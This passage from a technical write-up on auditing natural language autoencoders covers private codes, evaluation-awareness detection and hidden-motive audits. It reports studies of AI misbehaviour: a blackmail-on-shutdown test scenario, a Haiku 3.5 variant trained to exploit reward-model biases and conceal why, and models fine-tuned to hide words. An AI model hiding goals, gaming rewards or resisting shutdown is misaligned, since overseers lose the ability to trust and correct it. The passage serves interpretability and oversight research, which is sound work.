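The interval then becomes about 1.6 times as wide, and the survival rate could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.

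The intervals also don't account for the concept reader's mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 400 activations don't really contain the concept, and their explanations resemble those of other activations that lack it. About 17 of them will be among the 120 in the "neither" column. Removing all 20 raises the survival rate to 179/380, or 47%.

In this sample, 220 of the 280 explanations that mention a doctor (79%) are right. That share would fall to about 5% if only one activation in a hundred contained the concept.

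### Why the 60 unexplained recoveries need checking

In 60 cases, a quarter of all correct recoveries, the reconstruction contains a doctor that the explanation never states. False alarms account for only a few of these. When the activation lacks the concept and the explanation doesn't state it, the reader finds a doctor in 20 of 540 reconstructions, or 3.7%. At that rate, the 180 cases where the activation has the concept but the explanation doesn't state it would produce about seven false alarms, so something in the other 53 or so explanations must be leading the reconstructor to a doctor.

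One possibility is that the explanation quotes the source. The reconstructor is built from the target model's own layers, so if it receives enough of the original text, it can probably infer the doctor. Bazzani and Mossing found conditions that would allow this in an NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive source tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 source tokens reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full NLA reached about 0.8. Quotation could therefore account for much of that NLA's score, although its results on their other tests suggest that this wasn't yet a serious problem.

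To separate the possible causes, the tester can first have a judge reread the 60 explanations for wording it missed. Next, a blind reader, like the one Lek and colleagues use to measure utility, answers "Is the user a doctor?" from each explanation alone. The tester mixes in explanations of activations where the user is a nurse on a similar ward. If the blind reader also answers "yes" for the nurses, the explanations convey the ward but not the profession. Finally, an independent reconstructor rebuilds the activations from the same explanations.

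Suppose the judge finds a missed mention in 5 of the 60, and the blind reader identifies a doctor in 25 of the other 55 without mistaking the nurses for doctors. The independent reconstructor recovers the doctor in 22 of those 25, but in only 4 of the remaining 30. It also recovers the doctor in 165 of the 180 cases where the concept was originally both stated and recovered, so it works well on this concept. The 25 then look like ordinary implication, and most of the 30 look like a private code or a habit that the original pair shares.

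The 60% recovery rate therefore includes 30 explanations from which a person would learn nothing about the doctor. It excludes the 40 that state the doctor but don't lead to a recovery. A person could learn about the doctor from 220 + 5 + 25 = 250 of the 400 explanations, or 62.5%.

A report of the audit should let someone else repeat this reasoning. It should include:

- the definition of the concept, with the near misses in the negative set
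- the model version, layer and token position
- the concept reader's sensitivity and specificity on new texts, and the thresholds for $h$ and $\hat h$
- the number of explanations per activation and the sampling settings
- the counts for all eight outcomes, with intervals based on whole conversations
- the results with mismatched explanations and an independent reconstructor
- a few randomly chosen explanations for each outcome

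The random examples matter because a tester who picks them by hand will tend to pick the most striking ones.

### Content that the verbalizer leaves out

Dingeto's synthetic stories let researchers measure how much a verbalizer leaves out, because the right answer is always known. Some stories are about a named person in a place. Others are set in a marketplace and have five slots: a customer, a shop, an item, a payment and an outcome. The first three slots appear before the point where Dingeto takes the activation, and the other two appear only after it.

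For some slots in the marketplace stories, a linear probe identified the right word 55–72% of the time, but the verbalizer did so only 15–26% of the time. Dingeto calls this a readout gap, as opposed to a storage gap, where the activation lacks the content. The customer, shop and item each have 10 to 20 possible values, so guessing would be right 5–10% of the time, which means the verbalizer was still getting some information from the activation.

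The gap also varied between training runs. In the original stories, one slot was fully decodable, but the share of explanations that stated it correctly ranged from 44% to 96% depending on the random seed. If an NLA omits a concept that a probe finds easily, retraining it with a different seed alone may change the result.

Training itself can also make a verbalizer drop a concept. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why information might be missing from explanations: the activation doesn't contain it, training doesn't reward it, or the NLA hasn't yet learned to report it. They tracked their tests over 500 training steps, averaging 12 runs, and found three patterns that might correspond to these reasons:

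| Pattern during training | Examples | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little change after 100 steps | Bloggers' ages | Little information in the activation |
| Early rise, then a fall | The era of a book, the method behind a maths answer | Not valuable enough for reconstruction |
| Steady rise for most of training | Secret words, injected concepts | Not yet fully learned |

The early rise followed by a fall is the most informative pattern, because the scores fell while the reconstruction reward kept improving. The NLA had been able to report the information and then reported it less. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction replaced it. A flat line is weaker evidence, since the reward might never have favoured the concept. A tester with access to earlier versions of the NLA can plot a concept's statement rate in the same way, and may find that an earlier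 version is better for that concept.

### Private codes

All five of Dingeto's standard training runs, three on the original stories and two on the marketplace, produced private codes. In each run, some slots contained words that were usually false but that the reconstruction depended on. In these slots, the share of grounded words exceeded the share of true words by 30 to 80 percentage points.

A code like this can develop without anything like an intent to deceive. Suppose the verbalizer tends to write "market" when the story is set in a forest. The reconstructor learns to return the average of the activations that come with the word "market", and most of those are from forest stories. The reconstruction is accurate, so the verbalizer gets a good reward and training doesn't correct the word. In a survival test, a probe would detect the forest in both $h$ and $\hat h$, but the explanation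 would never mention it.

In the marketplace stories, one code used a slot whose real value appears only after the activation. The activation can't contain that value, so the word in the slot can't describe it. The pair was using the sentence to pass along other information.

The warm start and the Kullback–Leibler penalty protect against gibberish, but "market" is perfectly readable, so neither would necessarily prevent this kind of code.

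Dingeto tested the codes by replacing the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's outputs. The share of grounded words in the coded slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded.

This pattern suggests that the problem lies in the original pair. If the independent reconstructor were simply weaker, it would respond less to all wording, and true claims would lose their grounding too. It evidently responded to "forest" when the story was set in a forest, but had never learned that "market" could stand for one. The overall reconstruction score $\tilde r$ also fell by 0.17–0.38 with the independent reconstructor. It fell by only about 0.003 on models that Dingeto had trained to avoid the problem, which is further evidence that the independent reconstructor was capable of reconstructing activations.

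An independent reconstructor might still fail because the verbalizer's sentence structure differs from what it was trained on. Dingeto therefore trained another one on descriptions that kept the slot words but changed the sentence frames and slot order. The results were within about 0.05 of the earlier ones across three seeds, so unfamiliar phrasing doesn't explain the drop.

It is unclear how common such codes are in NLAs for real models. The synthetic stories have a handful of slots with at most 20 words each, so a code is easy to learn, and the explanation has few other ways to carry information. Real explanations are much longer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* predicted that a released Qwen NLA would have a private dialect, but the prediction failed, because paraphrases by another model usually did little damage.

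At the same amount of rewording, the outside model's paraphrases still did slightly more damage than the verbalizer's own alternative words, by 7.3% of the distance to another activation's explanation (standard error 3.4). More importantly, paraphrasing can't expose a code made of false facts, because it leaves those facts in place.

A tester could look for one in a real NLA by training a reconstructor on activations paired with summaries of the source text. The warm start already produces such a reconstructor, since at that stage it has not been trained on the verbalizer's explanations. But the verbalizer learned from the same summaries, so the two may share conventions. Summaries by a different model would make a cleaner test. The tester should first confirm that the new reconstructor responds to true statements of the concept, because otherwise a low recovery rate means very little.

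A false text explanation can score well on reconstruction, so a good score can't replace a check on the activation itself.

### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's proposed remedy changes the target model instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds small linear classifiers called heads while the target model is training. Each head reads the activation at one layer and predicts chosen facts about the text, such as whether a particular word appeared recently. The training loss is

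$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $\theta$ stands for the target model's weights, $\phi$ for the heads' weights, $y$ for the correct facts, and $w$ sets how much the heads matter. Training adjusts the model as well as the heads, so the model learns to keep the chosen facts where a linear classifier can find them. The heads and the model could adapt to each other, so Dingeto measures success only with new probes.

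Dingeto arrived at this method after two simpler ideas failed. The first was to train the target model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions. This erased content that probes had been able to read, because the reconstructions never contained everything in the activations. The second was to rely on a fixed probe, but the model kept changing, and within 1,500 further training steps the probes were close to chance. The information was still there, since a linear map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy. A tester who reuses an old probe on an updated model could easily mistake this drift for a missing concept.

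RECAP worked almost perfectly on the synthetic stories. In all five runs, new probes read the chosen content with 100% accuracy. New NLAs trained on these models stated it correctly nearly every time, and none developed private codes. The NLA training was the same as before, so the readout gap and the codes seem to depend on how clearly the target model stores the content.

The results for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, were more mixed. Dingeto continued its training with heads for 64 common content words and trained a new NLA on the result:

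| | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a new probe | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Stated words that were true | 6% | 44% |
| Words in the recent text that were stated | 7% | 29% |
| Grounded share minus true share | 42 points | 33 points |

The verbalizer's output became far more truthful, and two more seeds gave similar results. But more than half of its words were still false, and the gap between grounded and true words shrank only slightly. On the real model, RECAP didn't remove the false wording that the reconstruction relied on.

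Dingeto then looked for the point where the remaining content was lost. After a redesign of how the activation enters the verbalizer, a classifier could read the chosen words from the verbalizer's internal state just before it began to write, with a score of 0.79–0.81. But only 56–63% of the words it then wrote were true, so the verbalizer had received the information and lost some of it while turning it into text. A larger model, a direct reward for truth and several other changes did not close the gap. The same check could help with any concept that is stored but unsaid, since it distinguishes a verbalizer that never received the concept from one that received it but left it out of the text.

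RECAP raises the model's prediction loss by an amount that depends on how much content the model has to keep readable. With 64 words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats per token, an increase that wasn't clearly different from zero and that lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1%. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by roughly 13–18%. The choice of target also affects whether the content becomes readable. In one run with 512 rare words, the heads achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent", and new probes showed that nothing had become readable. Giving more weight to the cases where a word was present fixed this.

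Most of the improvement also disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto continued training without the heads. Using the heads on every tenth step preserved much of it. Words outside the chosen set never became easier to read.

RECAP is of little use for auditing an existing model, because it can't be added to a frozen model, and further training produces a different model. It could suit a developer who knows before training which concepts will need checking. Even then, the probe is more reliable than the explanation. On Pythia, a new probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965 when RECAP was used and 0.823 when it wasn't.

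### Knowledge that comes from the verbalizer

A verbalizer is a language model, so it can add facts from its own training to an explanation. Suppose the source text mentions Addenbrooke's, a hospital in Cambridge, and the explanation describes the user as working in Cambridge. The target model may have represented the city in the activation, or the verbalizer may have inferred the city from the activation's representation of the hospital. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so both have learned nearly the same facts, and the explanation would look the same either way.

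*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model with no special training for the task. LIT trains the model to answer questions about activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as which currency a country uses. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the model that received the source text and the question, but no activations.

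For Llama-3.1-8B, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%, while the baseline given only the text also averaged 64%. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the source text from a layer's activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text, which again averaged 64%. A high score on these questions therefore can't show that a method reveals anything about the target model beyond its input text.

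To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of fictional people. In one version, each person's details fit their name, so a reader could often guess the country from the name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details between people, LIT was right 3% of the time, even though the target had learned the new facts. LIT's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones. When the details were also invented, LIT was never right.

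They also did the reverse, training the verbalizer but not the target on invented facts. A verbalizer that reported only information from the target would have scored zero, but LIT scored 12–45%, depending on the attribute. The verbalizer's training data had at most ten answers per attribute, so lucky guesses may explain much of this, but those guesses would still have come from the verbalizer's training rather than from the target.

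These results give reason to suspect that NLAs have the same fault, but they don't show that NLAs have it to the same degree. The experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and mostly short factual questions. The secret-word experiments with moon, ship and snow are contrary evidence, because a verbalizer using only the text and its own knowledge couldn't have distinguished the three versions of each model.

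In the worked audit, the verbalizer's own knowledge is a plausible source of the claim in the 30 cases where a doctor is absent from $h$ but appears in both $z$ and $\hat h$. The tester can give the source text to an ordinary copy of the verbalizer's base model and ask whether the user is a doctor. If the copy usually answers no, the verbalizer probably didn't guess the claim from the text. If it usually answers yes, the result is ambiguous because the target may have made the same inference, and the tester would need a more sensitive reader on $h$ to settle it.

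A stronger test uses cases where the target and the verbalizer disagree, as Li and colleagues suggest. The tester could fine-tune the target until it places Addenbrooke's in Leeds, leave the verbalizer unchanged, and see which city appears in the explanation.

### Using a verbalizer from another model

Another way to control for the verbalizer's knowledge is to use a second verbalizer built from a different model. It would have learned different facts and would make different mistakes, so a claim that appears in both explanations would be more credible. However, each model has its own activation space, so this method requires translating between them.

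Li and colleagues trained Ministral-8B, a model from another family, to answer questions about Llama's activations. Ministral scored 0–20% on the six kinds of fact, whereas Llama scored 41–84% on its own activations. If Ministral's explanation of an activation left out a concept, that would be almost no evidence that the activation lacked it.

The more recent *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results. It uses one shared verbalizer for several target models. A small adapter for each model and layer converts activations into inputs the verbalizer can use. According to the abstract, this is competitive with strong methods in which a model explains its own activations. When the researchers tested the components separately, they found that training the verbalizer mainly improved how it carried out the task, while the adapter supplied the facts and meaning from the activation.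 A concept can therefore also be lost in the adapter. Before relying on an adapter, a tester should plant a known concept in the target's activations and confirm that it reaches the explanation.

A small informal experiment tried something similar with released NLAs. It used a linear map to convert 45 SAE feature directions from Qwen2.5-7B into Gemma-3-27B's activation space, then had the Gemma verbalizer describe them. On average, the descriptions were clearly closer to the Qwen verbalizer's description of the same feature than to its descriptions of the other features. However, the Gemma verbalizer described a feature for food and recipes as being about preparing mushrooms, which kept the general subject but added a detail that the original feature didn't have. Agreement between two verbalizers is therefore better evidence for a general subject, such as medicine, than for a specific concept,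 such as doctor.

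## Testing concepts that the text cannot confirm

A conversation may show whether the user is a doctor, but it can't show whether the model suspects it is being tested. Nobody has labelled examples of such suspicions or of hidden goals, so a tester can't simply count how many explanations are right about them.

When the text cannot confirm a concept, the tester can change something that should strengthen or weaken it, then check whether the explanations mention it more or less often. Suppose they mention a suspicion of being tested in 20% of transcripts when the prompt is obviously artificial and in 5% when it is realistic. The model's true level of suspicion is still unknown in both cases, but the rate of mentions has changed in the expected direction. The main risk is that the change affects the verbalizer by some route other than the model's suspicion. An artificial prompt reads like a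 test whether or not the model has noticed, so explanations that merely described the prompt would show the same pattern.

### Suspicion of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach on Claude Opus 4.6. One of their examples is a simulated scenario that tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model doesn't blackmail him and its reasoning never mentions a test, but an explanation of its activations includes the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

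To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation of the activation at each token. They counted a transcript as aware if a grader model found a reference to an evaluation in any of the 50 explanations. The grader had to distinguish real references ("this is a safety evaluation context") from descriptions of a task's format ("Indian chemistry exam format"). It agreed with two authors' labels on 97% of 186 explanations.

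That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because one false alarm in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader raised false alarms on just 1% of explanations, it would flag

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. Ordinary user conversations provide a better check. Anthropic reports that the method found awareness in fewer than 1% of them, so on this kind of text the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.02% per explanation. It could be higher on exam questions, where a description of the format is easier to confuse with a reference to a test.

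The researchers applied the method to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations, using 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as a control. The method flagged two control transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. Taking this 4% as a rough noise floor, the researchers found awareness above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its responses. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. With only 50 control transcripts, the true floor could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so SWE-bench Verified clearly differs from ordinary coding, but an evaluation barely above 5% may not.

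The study made three comparisons:

| Comparison | What changed | Effect on awareness in explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and real use | The whole transcript | Generally higher on evaluations |
| More realistic prompts | The wording of the user's prompt | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise |
| Steering | The model's activations | Higher with positive steering and lower with negative steering on all six evaluations |

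Steering is the strongest of these tests because the first two comparisons change the text, so the explanations might only reflect how much that text looks like an evaluation. One edit turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. An explanation that called the original a "GPQA-style question", after a well-known science benchmark, would naturally drop that label after the edit, whether or not the model represented either version as an evaluation.

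For the steering test, the researchers kept the prompts the same and added or subtracted the direction for "I am being tested" that they had found with matched prompts. They did this at every layer, at about a tenth of the typical activation length. In older data from three alignment evaluations, subtracting more of the direction steadily reduced awareness of being tested in both the explanations and the responses.

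With positive steering, the added vector is also present at the layer the NLA reads, so the explanations may simply describe that vector, as they describe other injected concepts. Negative steering is more informative because it reduced mentions that had appeared without any intervention. But steering can also change what the model writes, so a cleaner test would keep the responses fixed too.

### Why the percentages don't measure belief

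The awareness rate depends on how many tokens the tester samples, so a rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model puts the chance of a test at 26%, or that it suspects one 26% of the time. If every explanation has the same independent chance of mentioning an evaluation, a rate of 26% with 50 tokens corresponds to a chance of about 0.6% per explanation. The same transcripts would give a rate of about 6% with 10 tokens and about 70% with 200. Explanations from one transcript are correlated, so the real rates would probably vary less with the number of tokens, but the choice of 50 is still arbitrary.

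The method can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail evaluation, the model's responses mentioned a test more often than the explanations did. A random sample of tokens can easily miss the written suspicion, which takes up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But even explanations of the tokens right next to it didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes something.

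One could instead ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The authors prefer NLAs because the question might lead the model to a conclusion it hadn't reached while responding, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

The study tests only whether $z$ states the concept. A full survival test would also run a concept reader for "I am being tested" on $h$ and $\hat h$ at the same 50 tokens. On the blackmail evaluation, this could show whether the verbalizer leaves out a suspicion that is present in the activations next to the written suspicion. The tester could build this reader from prompts like those that produced the steering vector, but the steering experiment should use a reader built from different prompts. Adding a vector always raises the score along its own direction, so a reader based on the same vector would confirm very little.

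Sometimes an explanation leads to a prediction that researchers can check outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian even before that word. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. Across five such transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the explanations mentioned the reply's language well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

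### A planted motive

A developer can also train the concept into the model, and so know the right answer even though no conversation reveals it. Anthropic did this with the Haiku 3.5 variant that exploits the biases of reward models. Its pretraining data included documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 such biases. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide the reason.

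In the audit, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model by questioning it and using various tools. The agent succeeded only if its report established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Listing odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes, wasn't enough. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

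If runs were independent, ten runs with an NLA would include at least one success 72–80% of the time, compared with at most 26% for ten runs without an NLA. But the developer would still have to recognise the correct report among several wrong ones.

In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA across the response and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. It also gave no benefit when the agents could search the pretraining data alone, because they usually found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

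The grading leaves some room for doubt. Two authors graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions for the grader, Opus 4.6, until its grades matched theirs, so its agreement on those reports isn't an independent check. They also told it to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because an earlier version had undervalued such evidence. That seems fair, but it lets an agent succeed by quoting an explanation that names the motive.

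A more serious question is where the explanations got the motive. The researchers started the NLA from the audited model itself, as they would in a real audit. The NLA's training data contained none of the planted documents, but its starting weights already held information from them, so the verbalizer could have supplied the motive from its own weights. This matters for a survival test, which is about what the activation contains, though it may not matter to an auditor, who learns what information the model holds either way.

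The difference between layers is some evidence that the activation contributed to the mention of the motive. The motive appeared only in explanations from the NLA for the layer just before the midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases instead. If those NLAs also started from the audited model, their verbalizers had the same background knowledge, so this knowledge alone wasn't enough to make an explanation mention the motive.

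A full survival test would run a probe for reward-model bias on $h$ and $\hat h$ at the start of the assistant's turn, where the explanations mentioned the motive most often. The tester could also give the same activations to an NLA built from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never saw the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs seem to work well across versions of a model but haven't studied this carefully.

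### Reading the difference between two models

Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied this using the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. The NLAs' verbalizers had never been trained on the fine-tuned versions they were used to explain, so they could not have learned from training what fine-tuning had added. The researchers gave the verbalizers the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text.

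Explaining the difference between two activations makes sense only if subtracting activations also subtracts their meanings. The word analogies tested this. Explanations of vectors like "king" minus "man" plus "woman" usually included the fourth word, "queen", and almost never the subtracted one. The fourth word appeared even more often, 91–95% of the time, in explanations that mentioned neither of the added words. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer first described an added word and then moved on to a related one.

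The researchers then tested how well each NLA reconstructed the activations of 20 fine-tuned versions of its model, each trained to conceal a different word. The shift in the next table is the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original activations, divided by the variance used to calculate FVE.

| Model | Shift, ordinary prompts | Change in FVE | Shift, prompts asking for the word | Change in FVE |
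|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | +0.091 | 0.30 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | +0.045 | 0.26 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | +0.048 | 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | −0.075 | 0.72 | −0.309 |

Light fine-tuning did little harm except in Llama, but heavy retraining on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens made the original NLA unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder.

These FVE figures don't show that the hidden word survived. A reconstructor that ignored the fine-tuning completely and returned Qwen's original activation would still have an FVE of about $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$ on ordinary prompts. A more direct test would reconstruct both activations and compare the change between them with the real change:

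$$\cos\left(\hat h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \hat h_{\text{original}},\; h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}\right)$$

The tester would need to average over several explanations of each activation, because random variation in the verbalizer's wording could otherwise obscure a small change. A probe for the hidden word could then show whether the recovered change included the word itself.

The NLAs named the hidden word from a difference for most of the fine-tuned models. In those cases, the most informative tokens came before the user's message. Activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor doesn't need a clever prompt. But running 20 prompts only produces the same activation 20 times, so the results don't count as independent tests.

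Some words appeared regardless of the activation. With Qwen, "book" appeared in the explanations for 40% of the differences from models that were hiding another word, so an auditor who saw it in one explanation would have learned very little. Most of the other words rarely appeared for the wrong model.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also continued training two of the NLAs on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven hidden words not used in that training, the share of Qwen explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Naming the word earned 1 point, while improving the reconstruction from a cosine of 0.8 to a perfect 1 would earn only 0.4. Training could therefore favour explanations that contain the word even if this doesn't improve $\hat h$, which makes a separate check on recovery more important.

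NLAs did less well when fine-tuning had taught a broad tendency. In three versions of Qwen trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, an agent read the explanations and tried to work out what the training had done. On a scale from 1 to 5, its reports averaged 2.67 with NLAs, 3.18 with activation oracles and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler methods. An agent that could only question the two models averaged 1.80. The NLA explanations often began with labels such as "Blog-style article tone", and the agent often took these for the main finding, so it could miss a concept that the explanation stated.

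### Where reading activations can help

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* offers a general argument about when such methods are useful. If the transcript already settles whether a claim is true, a monitor that reads the transcript can settle it too, and access to the activations adds nothing. To make this precise, let $\pi$ be one run of a model, including its weights, and let $A(\pi)$ be the set of claims true of that run. A monitor that observes $x$ can settle only the claims that are true of every run consistent with $x$:

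$$A_X(x) = \bigcap \{A(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}$$

Suppose two models produce the same conversation, but only one suspects a test. The transcript is consistent with both cases, so it can't show whether a model suspects a test, but the activations might. A monitor with both the transcript and the activations can beat one with the transcript alone only on claims that the transcript can't settle. A monitor with only the activations may do worse than one with only the transcript, since activations don't contain every detail of the conversation.

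The argument is about what information is available, not how easy it is to use. With a known model and a fixed text, the text determines the activations, so in principle someone with the weights could work out everything in them from the transcript. Nobody can do that by reading, so an explanation could still help by pointing out something a reader would otherwise miss, just as a summary can help with a long document.

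The paper's own experiments left out claims that the conversation can't settle. To test such claims, the paper proposes creating the internal state deliberately. A tester could steer a model towards different personas while keeping the transcript unchanged. A monitor that reads only the transcript would have to guess the persona, so any monitor that did better than chance must be getting information from the activations. The tester would need separate evidence that the steering worked, for example from how the model continues the conversation, and would need to check that the steered activations still resemble normal ones.

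By this standard, the hidden-word experiments are the strongest of the three studies above. The original and fine-tuned models read identical text, so the text can't reveal the word. Anthropic's steering test comes close, but it let the responses change.

### Predicting behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict what a model will do when someone edits its prompt. Their pipeline, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts. An agent then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

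In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a script with a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently misled it.

The researchers used such experiments to make claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus up to five calls to an interpretability tool.

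The predictor did no better when given output from NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs. This held for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, and with predictors from three model families. The researchers also had another model spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help. The predictor used the tools' output, which sometimes revealed a useful association, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the gains.

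The monitorability argument doesn't fully explain this failure. A transcript contains the parameter names but doesn't show whether the model would make the same mistake with different ones, so the tools could still have helped. A better explanation may be that the tools describe what an activation contains but rarely what it causes. The output nearly always described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. But for claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly described the feature as causing the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

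The activations that matter may also be in unexpected places. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user suggests that the person describing an ethical dilemma is in the wrong. They kept the model's response fixed and trained a small module to edit the model's activations so that its next-token predictions would match those with or without the suggestion. The most important edits were often at line breaks, punctuation and words in the question, which a predictor choosing activations to explain would probably overlook.

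The same study found that a module can match activations more closely but reproduce the model's behaviour less well. For a DeepSeek model, a module trained to match predictions removed 47.8% of the difference between the two sets of predictions. One trained to match activations removed only 20.4%, although it matched the activations better. These modules aren't NLAs, but the result is another reason to test what a reconstructed activation does in the model.

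CHIVE and the auditing game are compatible because they reward different things. The agent auditing Haiku 3.5 had to find a concept the model was hiding, and naming it was most of the task. The CHIVE predictor already had the part of the prompt in question and had to predict whether it mattered.

A survival test could help explain CHIVE's negative result. For the misread function, the concept might be "these two numbers are the limits of a range". The tester would check whether this concept was in $h$, $z$ and $\hat h$, do the same for other claims, and compare the predictor's accuracy when the concept survived and when it was lost. If the NLA helped only when the concept survived, better explanations might be enough. If the NLA didn't help even then, the predictor would need evidence about causes, such as the results of steering. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out steering because it would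 have let the predictor nearly run the experiment itself.
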